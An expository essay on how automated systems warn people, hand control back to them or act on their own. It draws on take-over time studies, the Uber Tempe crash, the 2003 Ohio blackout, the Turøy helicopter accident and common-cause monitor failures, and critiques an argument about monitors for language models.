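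A designer could imitate the remark with a few spaced messages. In the earlier model, where the fault grew steadily and the controller ran out of authority at 200 seconds, messages at a quarter, half and three quarters of full effort would come at 50, 100 and 150 seconds. With a deadband to keep turbulence from triggering repeats, the crew would hear three short messages in more than three minutes, which is too few to be annoying. On a routine flight with no growing fault, they would ideally hear none.

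Such messages are practical for one quantity, but an airliner or a refinery has hundreds of controllers, and three messages from each would create another alarm flood. The system therefore has to select which controllers' problems to report, based on what the other controllers are doing and how busy the crew are. A first officer makes that choice without much thought. Automating it is the general problem that Norman said nobody knew how to solve, and experiments with one display and one kind of fault don't address it.

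## How much time people need to take over, and what the machine can do without them

A warning is timely if its lead time is longer than H, the time people need to notice it, understand the situation and act. H varies between people and occasions, so a designer has to ask how many people would respond in time. Most measurements of H come from research on self-driving cars, because manufacturers need to know how quickly a driver who has been reading or watching a film can take back the wheel.

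### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. In nearly all of them, people sat in a simulated car that drove itself until it signalled them to take over or a hazard appeared. Take-over time was the time from that moment until they braked, steered or pressed a button.

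The experiments produced 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45. Drivers who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry.

Individuals vary more than group averages do. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that some participants could have taken much longer than the mean, and that collisions are the outliers. In the experiments that reported both figures, the mean was about 12% above the median, a sign of a long tail of slow responses. If individual times follow a log-normal distribution, a common model for response times, with that ratio and a mean of 2.72 seconds, then half of drivers respond within 2.4 seconds, but 5% need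 more than 5.3 seconds, 1% more than 7.4, and 0.1% more than 10.7. A warning given 2.72 seconds ahead would then come too late for about 40% of drivers.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiment:

| Condition | Change in average take-over time |
| --- | --- |
| More time available | 1.35 s longer |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s longer |
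| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | 0.29 s longer |
| Any take-over request, compared with none | 0.58 s shorter |
| Second take-over, compared with the first | 1.00 s shorter |
| Request by sound, compared with a visual one only | 1.41 s shorter |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound come from five or fewer experiments each.

Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time available, so these times don't measure only how fast they can react. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found that drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds when they had 3 seconds to respond, and 3.04 seconds when they had 7. Another review found that drivers also take over better when they have more time. An average of about three seconds therefore doesn't mean that three seconds is enough.

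The practice effect also makes the laboratory figures look too good. Participants take over for the second time in the same session or soon after it. An owner who seldom has to take over gets no such practice, so the slower first attempt is probably a better guide to how long that owner would need.

### Acting before understanding

Take-over time is measured up to the driver's first action, which may be the wrong one. To respond well, a driver has to look up, take in the scene, choose between braking and steering, and get hands and feet into position. Researchers can easily time the movements of the eyes and hands, but they can't see when the driver understands what is happening. Martens and Zhang note that their analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well.

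People can take control quickly without understanding what has gone wrong. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on how people detect failures in automatic systems, describes a 1968 simulator experiment in which pilots noticed an autopilot failure but sometimes misjudged it. Some blamed the wrong axis (pitch instead of roll, for example), switched off the wrong half of the autopilot, or switched off all of it when only part had failed. The crew of Air France 447 were flying by hand almost as soon as their autopilot disconnected, but more than four minutes later they still hadn't recognised the stall.

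Working through the diagnosis themselves may help people. In an experiment with 30 maritime students that Gawron describes, one group had to enter readings from the affected subsystems before a computer gave its advice, and the other received a fully automatic diagnosis. Both groups got the same advice, but the students with the automatic diagnosis took more wrong actions. Entering readings takes time, so this approach suits a ship's engine room better than a car.

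Two of the reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise estimate how much time a driver needs for a good take-over. One concluded that less than 7 seconds is too little for a fully distracted driver, and the other that 10 seconds seems adequate. Both figures are far longer than the average time to the first action.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with one operator behind the wheel, whose job was to watch the road and intervene in an emergency. Investigators from the NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data:

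| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the driving system did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44 | detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 | reclassified her as an unknown object and assumed she was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | alternated between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | 45 | classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 44 | classified her as an unknown object partly in its lane, and planned to steer around her |
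| 1.2 | 43 | classified her as a bicycle in its path, too late to steer around, and began to suppress braking |
| 0.2 | 41 | stopped suppressing braking, sounded an alert and began to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 39 | disengaged as the operator turned the steering wheel |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't calculate that she was moving across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary, and it expected vehicles and bicycles in the next lane to continue along that lane. It didn't predict that she would be in front of the car until 1.2 seconds before impact.

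Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a sharper onset of braking than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it did this out of concern about false alarms, which could have made the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. The operator got no alert during that second. After it, if the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

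The alert therefore came 0.2 seconds before impact, but even the fastest group in Zhang and colleagues' data would have needed 0.69 seconds. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down from about six seconds before the crash until about one second before it. She looked up before the alert sounded but still took about a second to start turning the wheel.

An alert at the start of the suppression would have given the operator 1.2 seconds, which is also less than most drivers need. To stop in time, a typical driver would have needed the alert about four seconds before impact, with 2.7 seconds to respond and a little over one to brake hard. By then the system had been tracking the woman for more than a second and had already changed its classification of her twice. It could have reported that it was unable to classify the object consistently, which is the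 kind of reflective judgement Norman wanted. But if the software often reclassified harmless objects at the roadside, the operator would have heard such reports all day.

The car could have slowed more by itself. The recorded speeds put it about 22 metres from her 1.2 seconds before impact. Local police calculated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. Braking that hard, after 0.2 seconds for the brakes to take hold, would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 14. If the car had skipped the one-second pause but kept to its own braking limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. The limits, which were also meant to prevent needless violent braking, therefore mattered more than the pause.

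Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history after reclassifying it, and to brake as hard as permitted even when a collision was unavoidable. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new software would have recognised the woman and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. Under the old braking limits, the car needed to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact to stop in time. If Uber's account is right, the revised car would have stopped without its operator's help.

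Uber also put a second operator back in its test cars and began to monitor the operators' attention as they drove. Before the crash, it had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely reviewed the recordings.

### Whether people in control notice sooner

A person driving the car by hand would have had a reason to look at the road. Critics of automation often assume that people generally notice faults sooner when they are controlling the system themselves, and Norman's thought experiment about the first officer depends on this assumption. Experiments testing it have given contradictory results.

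In 1977, Ephrath and Curry had 15 professional pilots land a simulated aircraft in zero visibility. As Gawron describes the study, the pilots flew both axes by hand, left both to the autopilot, or flew one by hand and left the other to the autopilot. They took longer to detect a failure on an axis they were flying by hand, and the only failures they missed completely were on hand-flown axes.

From 1978 onwards, Kessel and Wickens found that people detected changes in how controls behaved faster and more accurately when they were steering than when they watched an automatic system steer. Their participants used a joystick to follow a moving target, or watched the automatic system do it, and had to pull a trigger when they noticed a change. Parasuraman and colleagues had participants run several tasks at once, including looking after an engine display. Participants detected 70% of engine malfunctions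 when they did that task by hand, and less than 40% when they supervised an automatic system.

Kessel and Wickens first thought that people noticed the change through the feel of the joystick. To test this, they compared a joystick that resisted movement with one that didn't, but resistance made no difference to detection. Later they gave participants a second task. Mental arithmetic made people worse at detecting faults while watching, and a second steering task made them worse at it while steering. Automation had therefore changed which kind of extra work interfered with detection.

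In 1981 William Rouse offered an explanation that fits both sets of results. Controlling by hand helps if the work provides clues to the fault and the person has enough attention to spare to use them. In the joystick experiments, the fault changed how the target responded to the participants' own movements, so steering revealed it directly, and steering was all they had to do. Landing blind in gusty wind is much harder work. A pilot who is busy correcting for gusts may also correct for a fault without realising it, which hides the fault just as an autopilot's corrections would.

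Rouse's conditions give some reason to doubt the NTSB's view that the China Airlines captain would have noticed the growing corrections if he had been flying by hand. He would have had a clue from the wheel, but the emergency may have left him no attention to spare. Norman's arrangement is better on both counts, because the first officer only has to fly while the captain handles everything else.

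How quickly people detect a fault also depends heavily on what the fault looks like. In two experiments by Beringer, the second with Harris, pilots faced various malfunctions in a light-aircraft simulator:

| Malfunction | Pilots' response times (seconds) |
| --- | --- |
| Runaway roll, 12 to 15 degrees per second | 1.1 to 4.9 |
| Runaway pitch down | 3.6 to 15.8 |
| Commanded roll, 6 degrees per second | 11.8 to 53.8 |
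| Slow pitch, 0.2 degrees per second | 0.3 to 85.1 |
| Slowly drifting attitude indicator | 12.7 to 263 |

The FAA's old three-second allowance for a pilot's response in cruise fits only the most violent of these. A fault that produces no movement can be even harder to notice. In the 1968 experiment, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling an axis, but only 5 of 216 in which it slowly drove the aircraft off course. They missed fewer when they had a caution light.

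All these participants knew they were in an experiment, and many were told to look for failures. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected fewer failures as the automatic system became more reliable, so supervisors of a system that almost never fails may do worse than these participants did.

### Ten seconds for the driver

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for cars that drive themselves within a motorway lane while the driver does something else. It applies on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a barrier or other separation between opposing traffic. It originally limited such cars to 60 km/h, and the current version allows up to 130 km/h.

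When the car needs the driver back, it must do the following:

1. It shows a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, and switches off any film or other entertainment on its own screens.
2. It keeps driving while it waits.
3. Within 4 seconds it makes the warning stronger and adds a vibration or a jolt.
4. If the driver hasn't taken over, it starts to stop by itself, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the first signal.
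5. It turns on its hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared until it stands still.

The log-normal estimate above implies that about one driver in 600 would need more than 10 seconds just to make a first movement, rising to about one in 110 among drivers holding a phone. But the car brakes if the driver is late, so missing the deadline doesn't in itself cause a crash. Braking is therefore a form of one of the designer's three options, making the outcome largely independent of H.

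The car also has to check that a driver is available before one is needed. It must detect at least two signs of availability in every 30 seconds, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. When the driver takes the wheel in response to a request, the car must confirm that they are also attentive, for example by checking that their eyes are on the road. A car can't check whether the driver understands the situation, so the rule relies on the closest signs that sensors can detect.

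A car at 130 km/h covers about 360 metres in the ten seconds it gives its driver to take over, and another 160 metres while it stops if the driver doesn't. To be able to stop before a planned event, such as the driver's exit from the motorway, it must alert the driver more than 500 metres ahead. A map makes that possible, but sensors often can't detect things that far away. The long-range radar on Uber's test car reached 180 metres, which a car at 130 km/h covers in 5 seconds. A car that first detects a blocked lane at that distance can stop gently in time only if it starts braking almost at once, so it can't wait ten seconds for its driver.

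The regulation therefore requires the car to deal with sudden hazards itself. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake, at full force if necessary, to avoid the collision or make it less severe. Uber's software instead handed the most urgent situations to the person and braked only gently. The ten-second rule has an exception for severe failures, such as a loss of power supply or braking. In those cases the car is allowed to start stopping immediately, and it might no longer be able to meet the other requirements.

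The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and now has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported. According to a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the draft, numbered 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. The forum also amended about 90 existing regulations so that they still apply to automated vehicles, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). These include vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals, which must rely on their own systems because nobody can take over.

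### Controllers that act without a person

Bainbridge wanted machines to respond automatically to failures that develop within seconds. For somewhat slower failures, she suggested that operators could "buy time" with responses they have practised until they are automatic. If there are too many actions for a person to complete in time, the machine should do some of them and leave the rest to a highly practised operator. This approach requires a realistic simulator, frequent training, and confidence that the designers have thought of every category of failure. Airlines can provide the training, but makers of private cars can't expect it of their customers.

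A fully automatic response raises the question of why anyone should trust it more than the automation that has just failed. One answer is to make it much simpler. Engineers call the arrangement a Simplex architecture, and it works as follows:

1. A complex controller, which may be too complicated to verify, runs the system in normal conditions.
2. Engineers build a simple backup controller and work out all the states from which it can still keep the system safe.
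3. Many times a second, a monitor checks whether the complex controller is about to take the system outside those states.
4. If it is, the backup takes over while it can still succeed.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and its backup controller can brake at 7 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.1 seconds. The car travels 2 metres during the delay and about 29 while braking, so the monitor has to switch controllers 31 metres from the obstacle, or 1.5 seconds before the car would reach it. If a driver with the average take-over time of 2.72 seconds had to brake instead, the warning would have to come at 83 metres, or 4.1 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle.

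The backup can therefore wait 2.6 seconds longer before it acts, which gives the monitor time to collect more evidence. With ten independent readings a second and a signal one standard deviation above the noise, Lorden's formula implies that the 26 extra readings would make false alarms hundreds of thousands of times rarer. Real readings are seldom independent, so the actual gain is smaller. A designer who worries about false alarms, as Uber did, still has a good reason to prefer automatic braking at the last safe moment to an early warning.

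A backup controller depends on what its monitor can detect. Uber's software didn't identify the woman as being in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, so a backup controller that relied on the same software would have acted just as late. The Volvo came from the factory with a separate system to avoid hitting pedestrians and cyclists, but it was designed to switch off while Uber's system was being tested.

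In 2014, the US Air Force began to equip its F-16 fighters with a fallback of this kind, called automatic ground-collision avoidance. While the pilot flies, a computer repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up hard at that moment, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path is about to touch the ground, the computer performs the manoeuvre and then gives control back to the pilot.

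The timing explains why the designers didn't rely on an alarm alone. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second loses 125 metres of height every second. Rolling level takes a second, and so 125 metres, and a 5 g pull-up takes about 210 more. To give a pilot three seconds to react, an alarm would have to sound 375 metres higher, which more than doubles the height needed to recover. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so an alarm that early would go off constantly, and pilots would want to disable it. An alarm is also useless to a pilot who has passed out. In 2016 a student over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled the F-16 out of its dive. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

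This fallback has an unusually easy task because the ground doesn't move, engineers can map it in advance, and a working aircraft with enough speed can nearly always avoid it by climbing. The system can still fail if a new mast is missing from the map, or if the aircraft is too slow or too badly damaged to pull up.

### When stopping is dangerous

A car has no escape route that is nearly always available. Stopping is usually its safest option, but a car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard, and one stopped on a railway crossing or in front of a fire station can be worse. The United Nations regulation therefore requires the car to stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances. It allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes while stopping, so that it can try to reach the hard shoulder. If the failure affects the sensors needed to change lanes, the car may have to stop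 where it is.

Moving out of the way can also do harm. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after some collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet because it had not detected that she was underneath. Staying still would have been safer, but the taxi had to detect her position to select that fallback.

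## When the monitor itself fails

Warnings, displays and automatic fallbacks all depend on a working monitor. People are no better at watching an alarm that rarely sounds than a plant that rarely goes wrong, which is why Bainbridge suggested "alarms on alarms".

A monitor can fail because it stops, because it has no sensor for the fault that occurs, or because the event that damages the system also disables the monitor. A second alarm can detect that the monitor has stopped, but it can't make up for a missing sensor, and a shared cause may disable both the monitor and the alarm.

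### The alarm that stopped in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, a blackout left 50 million people across the north-eastern United States and Ontario without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. It began in Ohio at FirstEnergy, a utility whose operators relied on alarm software to tell them when a power line disconnected. *August 14th Blackout*, the official report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, found that this software stalled while processing an alarm shortly after 14:14. New data piled up behind the stalled alarm, and the control room received no more alarms.

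| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility, AEP, phones about a line that briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy has no record of it |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarm software fails and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup fails |
| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarm software stays frozen |
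| 15:32 | A second major line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:41 | A third does the same |
| 15:42 | A control-room operator tells the computer staff that something is seriously wrong |
| 16:05:57 | A fourth major line disconnects under heavy load, and the blackout starts to spread |

The operators worked without alarms for almost an hour and a half before any of them reported the problem at 15:42. The cascade began 24 minutes later, about an hour after the first major line was lost. The investigators calculated that FirstEnergy could have averted the blackout by cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line disconnected.

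An ordinary alarm is silent when all is well, so operators can't tell a failed alarm from a healthy grid. When AEP phoned again at 15:19 to confirm that the line had disconnected, a FirstEnergy operator answered that the company had received no alarms and so saw no problem. The pens on the control room's paper charts drew flat lines at the last valid reading, and there is no sign that anyone noticed. The rest of the control system was still collecting accurate measurements and sending them to neighbouring companies. The operators could have looked up the state of each line themselves, but they didn't know they needed to.

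FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm software, although such systems can have one. An automatic warning did page the computer staff when each server failed, but they didn't tell the control room. After the restart at 15:08, the diagnostics showed all the expected programs running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem.

NERC sets reliability standards for the North American grid. Its *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations rather than to the software. The alarm software had failed before, and FirstEnergy had let trees grow into the space below its lines. Working alarms might not have prevented the blackout, since the operators didn't cut demand in the 24 minutes after they recognised the problem. But with working alarms, they would have had more than twice as long to understand what was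 happening.

### Heartbeats, watchdogs and test faults

A heartbeat is a signal that the monitor sends every few seconds to a separate receiver, which raises an alarm if the signal stops. A watchdog timer works similarly inside a computer. It counts down towards zero, and the program has to keep resetting it. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and restarts the computer or puts it into a safe state. Both methods help a monitor to "fail obviously", as Bainbridge wanted.

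NERC's *TOP-010-1(i)* now requires grid operators to have an "alarm process monitor" that notifies the system operators when the alarm processor fails. FirstEnergy's automatic pages had gone only to the computer staff. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives heartbeats and watchdogs as examples of such monitors.

A heartbeat proves only that the routine that sends it is still running. If a different routine processes the alarms, that routine can get stuck while the heartbeat continues. FirstEnergy's diagnostics had the same weakness, because they checked that the programs were running but not that alarms were coming out.

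A watchdog may detect a hang without being able to fix it. At FirstEnergy, the alarm software moved to the backup server in its stalled state, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Restarting the main server didn't clear the stall either. That night, FirstEnergy and the manufacturer concluded that only a "cold" restart of the whole control system would have worked. A watchdog that did an ordinary restart would have left the alarms frozen.

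Deliberate test faults check more of the system. For example, a computer could simulate a power line disconnecting every five minutes and check that the alarm reached the operators' screens. At FirstEnergy, this test would have failed by about 14:20, some 45 minutes before the first major line disconnected. But a test fault shows only that the monitor responds to the faults its designers thought to imitate.

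### A crack that the monitors missed

On 29 April 2016, an Airbus EC 225 LP helicopter carrying oil workers from a North Sea platform to Bergen was cruising at 2,000 feet when its main rotor came off. All 13 people on board died. Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the Air Accident Near Turøy, Øygarden Municipality, Hordaland County, Norway* (2018) traced the accident to a gear in the main gearbox that broke from metal fatigue, the gradual growth of a crack under repeated loads. The crew received no warning. The investigators found no sign that the chip detectors had malfunctioned or that mechanics had skipped an inspection.

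The helicopter had two systems for monitoring the gearbox. One used magnetic plugs to catch metal particles in the oil, because engineers expected a damaged bearing to shed particles well before it broke. The other recorded vibrations. Neither measured cracks directly. This crack began at a microscopic pit in the bearing surface and grew inwards, so the gear shed little metal. The vibration data showed no abnormal trend, and the Board concluded that the system could not detect fatigue fractures in gears of this type.

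The gear had shed about 28 square millimetres of metal from its surface before it broke up. Under the maintenance rules, mechanics had to remove a gearbox once they had collected 50 square millimetres of particles, or sooner if they found one large enough particle. Even if the plugs had caught everything, the total would have been below that limit. In the manufacturer's tests, the plugs caught only about 12% of the particles from this part of the gearbox. At that rate, they would have collected 3.4 square millimetres, and the gear would have had to shed more than 400 to reach the limit. Mechanics inspected the plugs six times in the gearbox's last 260 flight hours and found nothing.

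A similar gear had broken in 2009 on a related helicopter off Scotland. A chip detector caught a particle about 36 flying hours before that accident, but because of a misunderstanding nobody opened the gearbox. The manufacturer and the European regulator responded by improving particle detection and tightening inspections. They assumed that such a crack would shed enough metal to be found in time, but the 2016 crack did not shed enough.

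A heartbeat signal wouldn't have helped at Turøy, because it would have correctly shown that the monitors were running. Engineers could release particles on purpose and measure how many the plugs caught, but that wouldn't tell them how many a real crack would release. An independent sensor would have helped only if it measured something the crack changed.

The regulator let the helicopters fly again in October 2016, on condition that mechanics inspected the oil filters every 10 flight hours instead of every 400. Engineers then discovered that the oil cooler was trapping particles, so 44% of the debris never reached the filter. A new magnetic plug later raised the share of particles caught from 12% to 50%, but the Board warned that even the new plug couldn't guarantee a warning in time. It recommended that the regulator require gearboxes in which no internal failure can be catastrophic, because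 it might not be possible to design a warning system that works well enough.

### When one cause disables both

Google's cloud services rely on a program called Service Control to check whether each request is authorised. Google runs separate copies in different regions. On 12 June 2025, a policy update with some blank fields spread to all the regions within seconds. Every copy ran into the same programming error and kept crashing.

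*Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a page by Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's incident report on an outage. Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes, but the outage had also taken down Google's public status page, so Google couldn't post anything there for about an hour. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google's cloud, and it failed along with the services it watched, so they received no signal that anything was wrong.

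A customer that kept its own services off Google could still have lost its alarms. Grafana Cloud (2025), which sells monitoring services, warned that the outage might affect all its products, including alerting, wherever customers ran them, including on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds.

Physical sensors can share a cause of failure too. Aircraft carry several air-pressure probes so that pilots and computers can compare their readings. ATSB (2023), Australia's transport safety investigator, described one mistake that affected all four probes on an aircraft. During an engine test, ground crew left plastic covers on the probes with the heating on, and the covers melted. Some residue remained after cleaning, and a flight two days later had an altitude discrepancy of 340 feet.

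Help from outside may also depend on the faulty sensor. In October 1996, maintenance workers left tape over the static ports of an Aeroperú Boeing 757, the small openings used to measure outside air pressure. The crew declared an emergency and relied on the control tower for their altitude. But Ladkin (1996) pointed out that the tower's figures came from the aircraft's own transponder, which got them from the same ports. The aircraft hit the sea, killing all 70 people on board. According to an official Ladkin cited, the captain's altimeter still showed 9,500 feet at impact.

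The aircraft also had a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the surface and doesn't use the ports. *B752, en-route, vicinity Chancay Peru, 1996* notes that the crew didn't use it, and that they didn't respond correctly to stall and ground-proximity warnings that were working properly. An independent monitor may not help people who see several false readings and can't tell which instrument to believe.

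An accident can damage the gauge that should reveal it. At Fukushima in 2011, the water gauge in reactor Unit 1 compared the pressure from the water in the reactor with the pressure from a reference pipe full of water. If the reference pipe loses water, the gauge reads too high. For about five and a half hours on the morning of 12 March, it showed the water 1.3 metres above the top of the fuel, although the level had probably fallen below the fuel by then. TEPCO, the plant's operator, found that this reading roughly matched what the gauge would show if the reference pipe had lost part of its water. A later version of TEPCO's analysis noted that a second gauge read about 0.8 metres lower. Comparing the two would have revealed a problem, but both showed the fuel under water.

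### Why a second monitor helps less than expected

Suppose two monitors each miss 1% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. But if a tenth of each monitor's misses come from a shared cause, such as a common power supply or the same careless mechanic, both miss 0.1% of faults for that reason alone. Each also misses another 0.9% independently, so both miss a further 0.9% of 0.9%, or about 0.008%, by coincidence. In total, both miss about 0.108% of faults, nearly 11 times as many as independent monitors would.

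The table shows how many of a million faults would get past one, two or three such monitors:

| Share of misses with a common cause | One monitor | Two monitors | Three monitors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 198 | 101 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1,081 | 1,001 |
| All | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If a tenth of the misses are shared, adding a third monitor reduces the number of missed faults only from 1,081 to 1,001. Keeping two monitors and cutting the shared misses to 1% would reduce it to 198. A designer should therefore usually spend money on making the second monitor different before buying a third. The second monitor could use a different physical principle, power supply or software, and different people could maintain it.

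These percentages are only an illustration. In practice the shared part is hard to measure, because cases where both monitors fail are rare and the next one may have a cause nobody has seen before. Before June 2025, Google's regional copies might have looked almost independent.

More monitors also produce more false alarms. If either of two monitors can raise an alarm, and their false alarms seldom coincide, operators get nearly twice as many false alarms as they would with one. A designer can remove most false alarms by using three monitors and requiring at least two to agree, but then two monitors with a shared fault can outvote the one that is right.

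### Does every monitor need another monitor?

If a monitor can fail, it seems to need a second monitor, which needs a third, and so on without end. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, uses this regress as part of an argument that language models trained on human feedback can't be governed by norms. It applies to any system that has to notice when its own processing is going wrong, and runs as follows:

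1. The processing of any finite system will sometimes degrade, so the system needs a monitor that can stop it.
2. If the monitor works by inference, meaning that it computes a judgement such as "my processing is compromised", it relies on the same capacity that it is checking.
3. A compromised system can't reliably compute that it is compromised.
4. Checking the monitor would take another monitor, which would need checking in turn.

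Sarma concludes that only an interrupt from outside the reasoning process can end the regress. Sarma models this interrupt on the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove and on the hardware watchdog, which restarts a frozen program without diagnosing the fault. The paper's example of a system without one is an autopilot in a storm. If the instruments contradict each other, the autopilot supposedly can't detect the problem and carries on smoothly, while a human pilot feels an alarm that overrides everything else.

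Real autopilots don't behave like the one in the example. On Air France 447, the computers detected that the measured airspeeds disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. If Sarma replied that comparing airspeeds is an interrupt outside the control loop, then an autopilot could have the kind of interrupt it supposedly lacks. The comparison is also a computation, so the interrupt doesn't have to be free of inference.

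On the day of the 2003 blackout, MISO, the organisation that coordinated the grid in FirstEnergy's region, was using a program called a state estimator. It calculated which state of the grid best fitted the measurements and reported the size of the remaining mismatch. At about 12:15, the mismatch exceeded the acceptable limit because the program was treating a disconnected line as in service. The calculation had exposed a contradiction in the data, but an analyst had to find which line's status was wrong.

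People then caused much of the delay. The analyst had switched off the program's automatic runs while fixing the problem, forgot to switch them back on, and went to lunch. Someone discovered this at about 14:40, but the program then failed to find a solution because another line had disconnected. At 15:09, a MISO operator wrongly said that this line was in service. The program didn't find a solution until about 15:41 and was fully back in automatic operation only two minutes before the cascade began. Contradictory information evidently didn't prompt MISO's staff to stop.

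The second premise is the weak one, because a monitor that works by inference doesn't have to share the capacity it checks. It can run on another computer, use other sensors, or check data while its own calculation is sound, as the state estimator did. Sarma's argument is much stronger when the monitor does depend on the same capacity. FirstEnergy's alarm software couldn't raise an alarm about its own stall because the stall had stopped it from raising any alarms.

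Putting a monitor outside the reasoning process doesn't end the regress either, because that monitor can also fail. A watchdog's timer can break, or a faulty program can keep resetting it. But an endless chain of monitors is necessary only for certainty. If three monitors each miss 1% of faults independently, together they miss one in a million, which is reliable enough for many purposes. Two monitors can also check each other's heartbeat signals, so a third is needed only if both stop at once.

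The table supports part of Sarma's argument. When a system checks itself with the same capacity that has failed, all the misses are shared and extra monitors add nothing, as in the bottom row. Extra monitors do help if they are partly separate, as in the middle rows, until only the misses from shared causes are left.

Simple interrupts also detect fewer kinds of fault. A watchdog can detect that a program has missed a deadline, but not that four contaminated probes are giving a wrong altitude. To catch that, a monitor has to compare their readings with another source, such as a radio altimeter, and determine whether the difference makes sense. This monitor is more complicated, so it has more ways to fail, but a watchdog can at least check that it is still running.

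NERC removed the word "independent" from a draft of its alarm standard and allowed the monitor to run inside the same system as the alarm processor, as long as a failure of the alarm processor doesn't stop the monitor too.

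## Systems that diagnose and repair themselves

An autopilot alert or a watchdog detects one kind of trouble that its designers anticipated. Norman thought a monitor for anomalies that designers had not anticipated would need knowledge about the whole aircraft and a way to reason from it. Engineers have since built monitors of this kind for spacecraft and computer networks, and some of these monitors also repair the faults they find.

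### Tracing a fault from a wrong reading

Model-based diagnosis compares the real system with a model of a healthy one:

1. From the control settings and earlier readings, the model predicts what each sensor should show now.
2. The monitor subtracts the prediction from the actual reading. The difference is the residual, which stays near zero in a healthy system, apart from noise.
3. If some residuals are too large to be noise, the monitor looks for a fault that would produce that pattern.

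In Norman's fuel-leak incident, the gauge for tank 3 was falling. That is normal when the tank is feeding an engine, so a simple alarm on the gauge would not have sounded until the tank was low. But the second officer was feeding all three engines from tank 2, so the model would have predicted no change in tank 3.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that each engine burns 50 pounds of fuel a minute, tank 3 is in the right wing, and its gauge is falling by 50 pounds a minute. The noise in each gauge has a standard deviation of 50 pounds. A monitor that raises an alarm when a residual reaches four standard deviations would do so after about four minutes, when 200 pounds are missing. The real crew discovered their leak when the imbalance was about 2,000 pounds, which would take 40 minutes to develop at this rate.

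The falling gauge has at least three possible explanations. Tank 3 may be leaking, a valve may be in the wrong position so that engine 3 draws from tank 3, or the gauge may be faulty. After ten minutes, the residuals would be:

| Fault | Tank 3 | Tank 2 | All tanks together | Control wheel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leak from tank 3 | −500 lb | 0 | −500 lb | turned right |
| Valve in the wrong position | −500 lb | +500 lb | 0 | turned right |
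| Faulty gauge on tank 3 | −500 lb | 0 | −500 lb | centred |

The fourth column compares the total on the gauges with the amount the engines have burned. If the valve is in the wrong position, tank 2 is supplying two engines instead of three, so it holds 500 pounds more than predicted and no fuel is missing overall.

The leak and the faulty gauge produce identical fuel readings, however long the monitor waits. The monitor can distinguish them by checking the control wheel, because the autopilot turns it only if the right wing has really lost fuel. Checking the wheel alone can't distinguish a leak from a wrong valve position, but checking both the wheel and tank 2 can distinguish all three faults.

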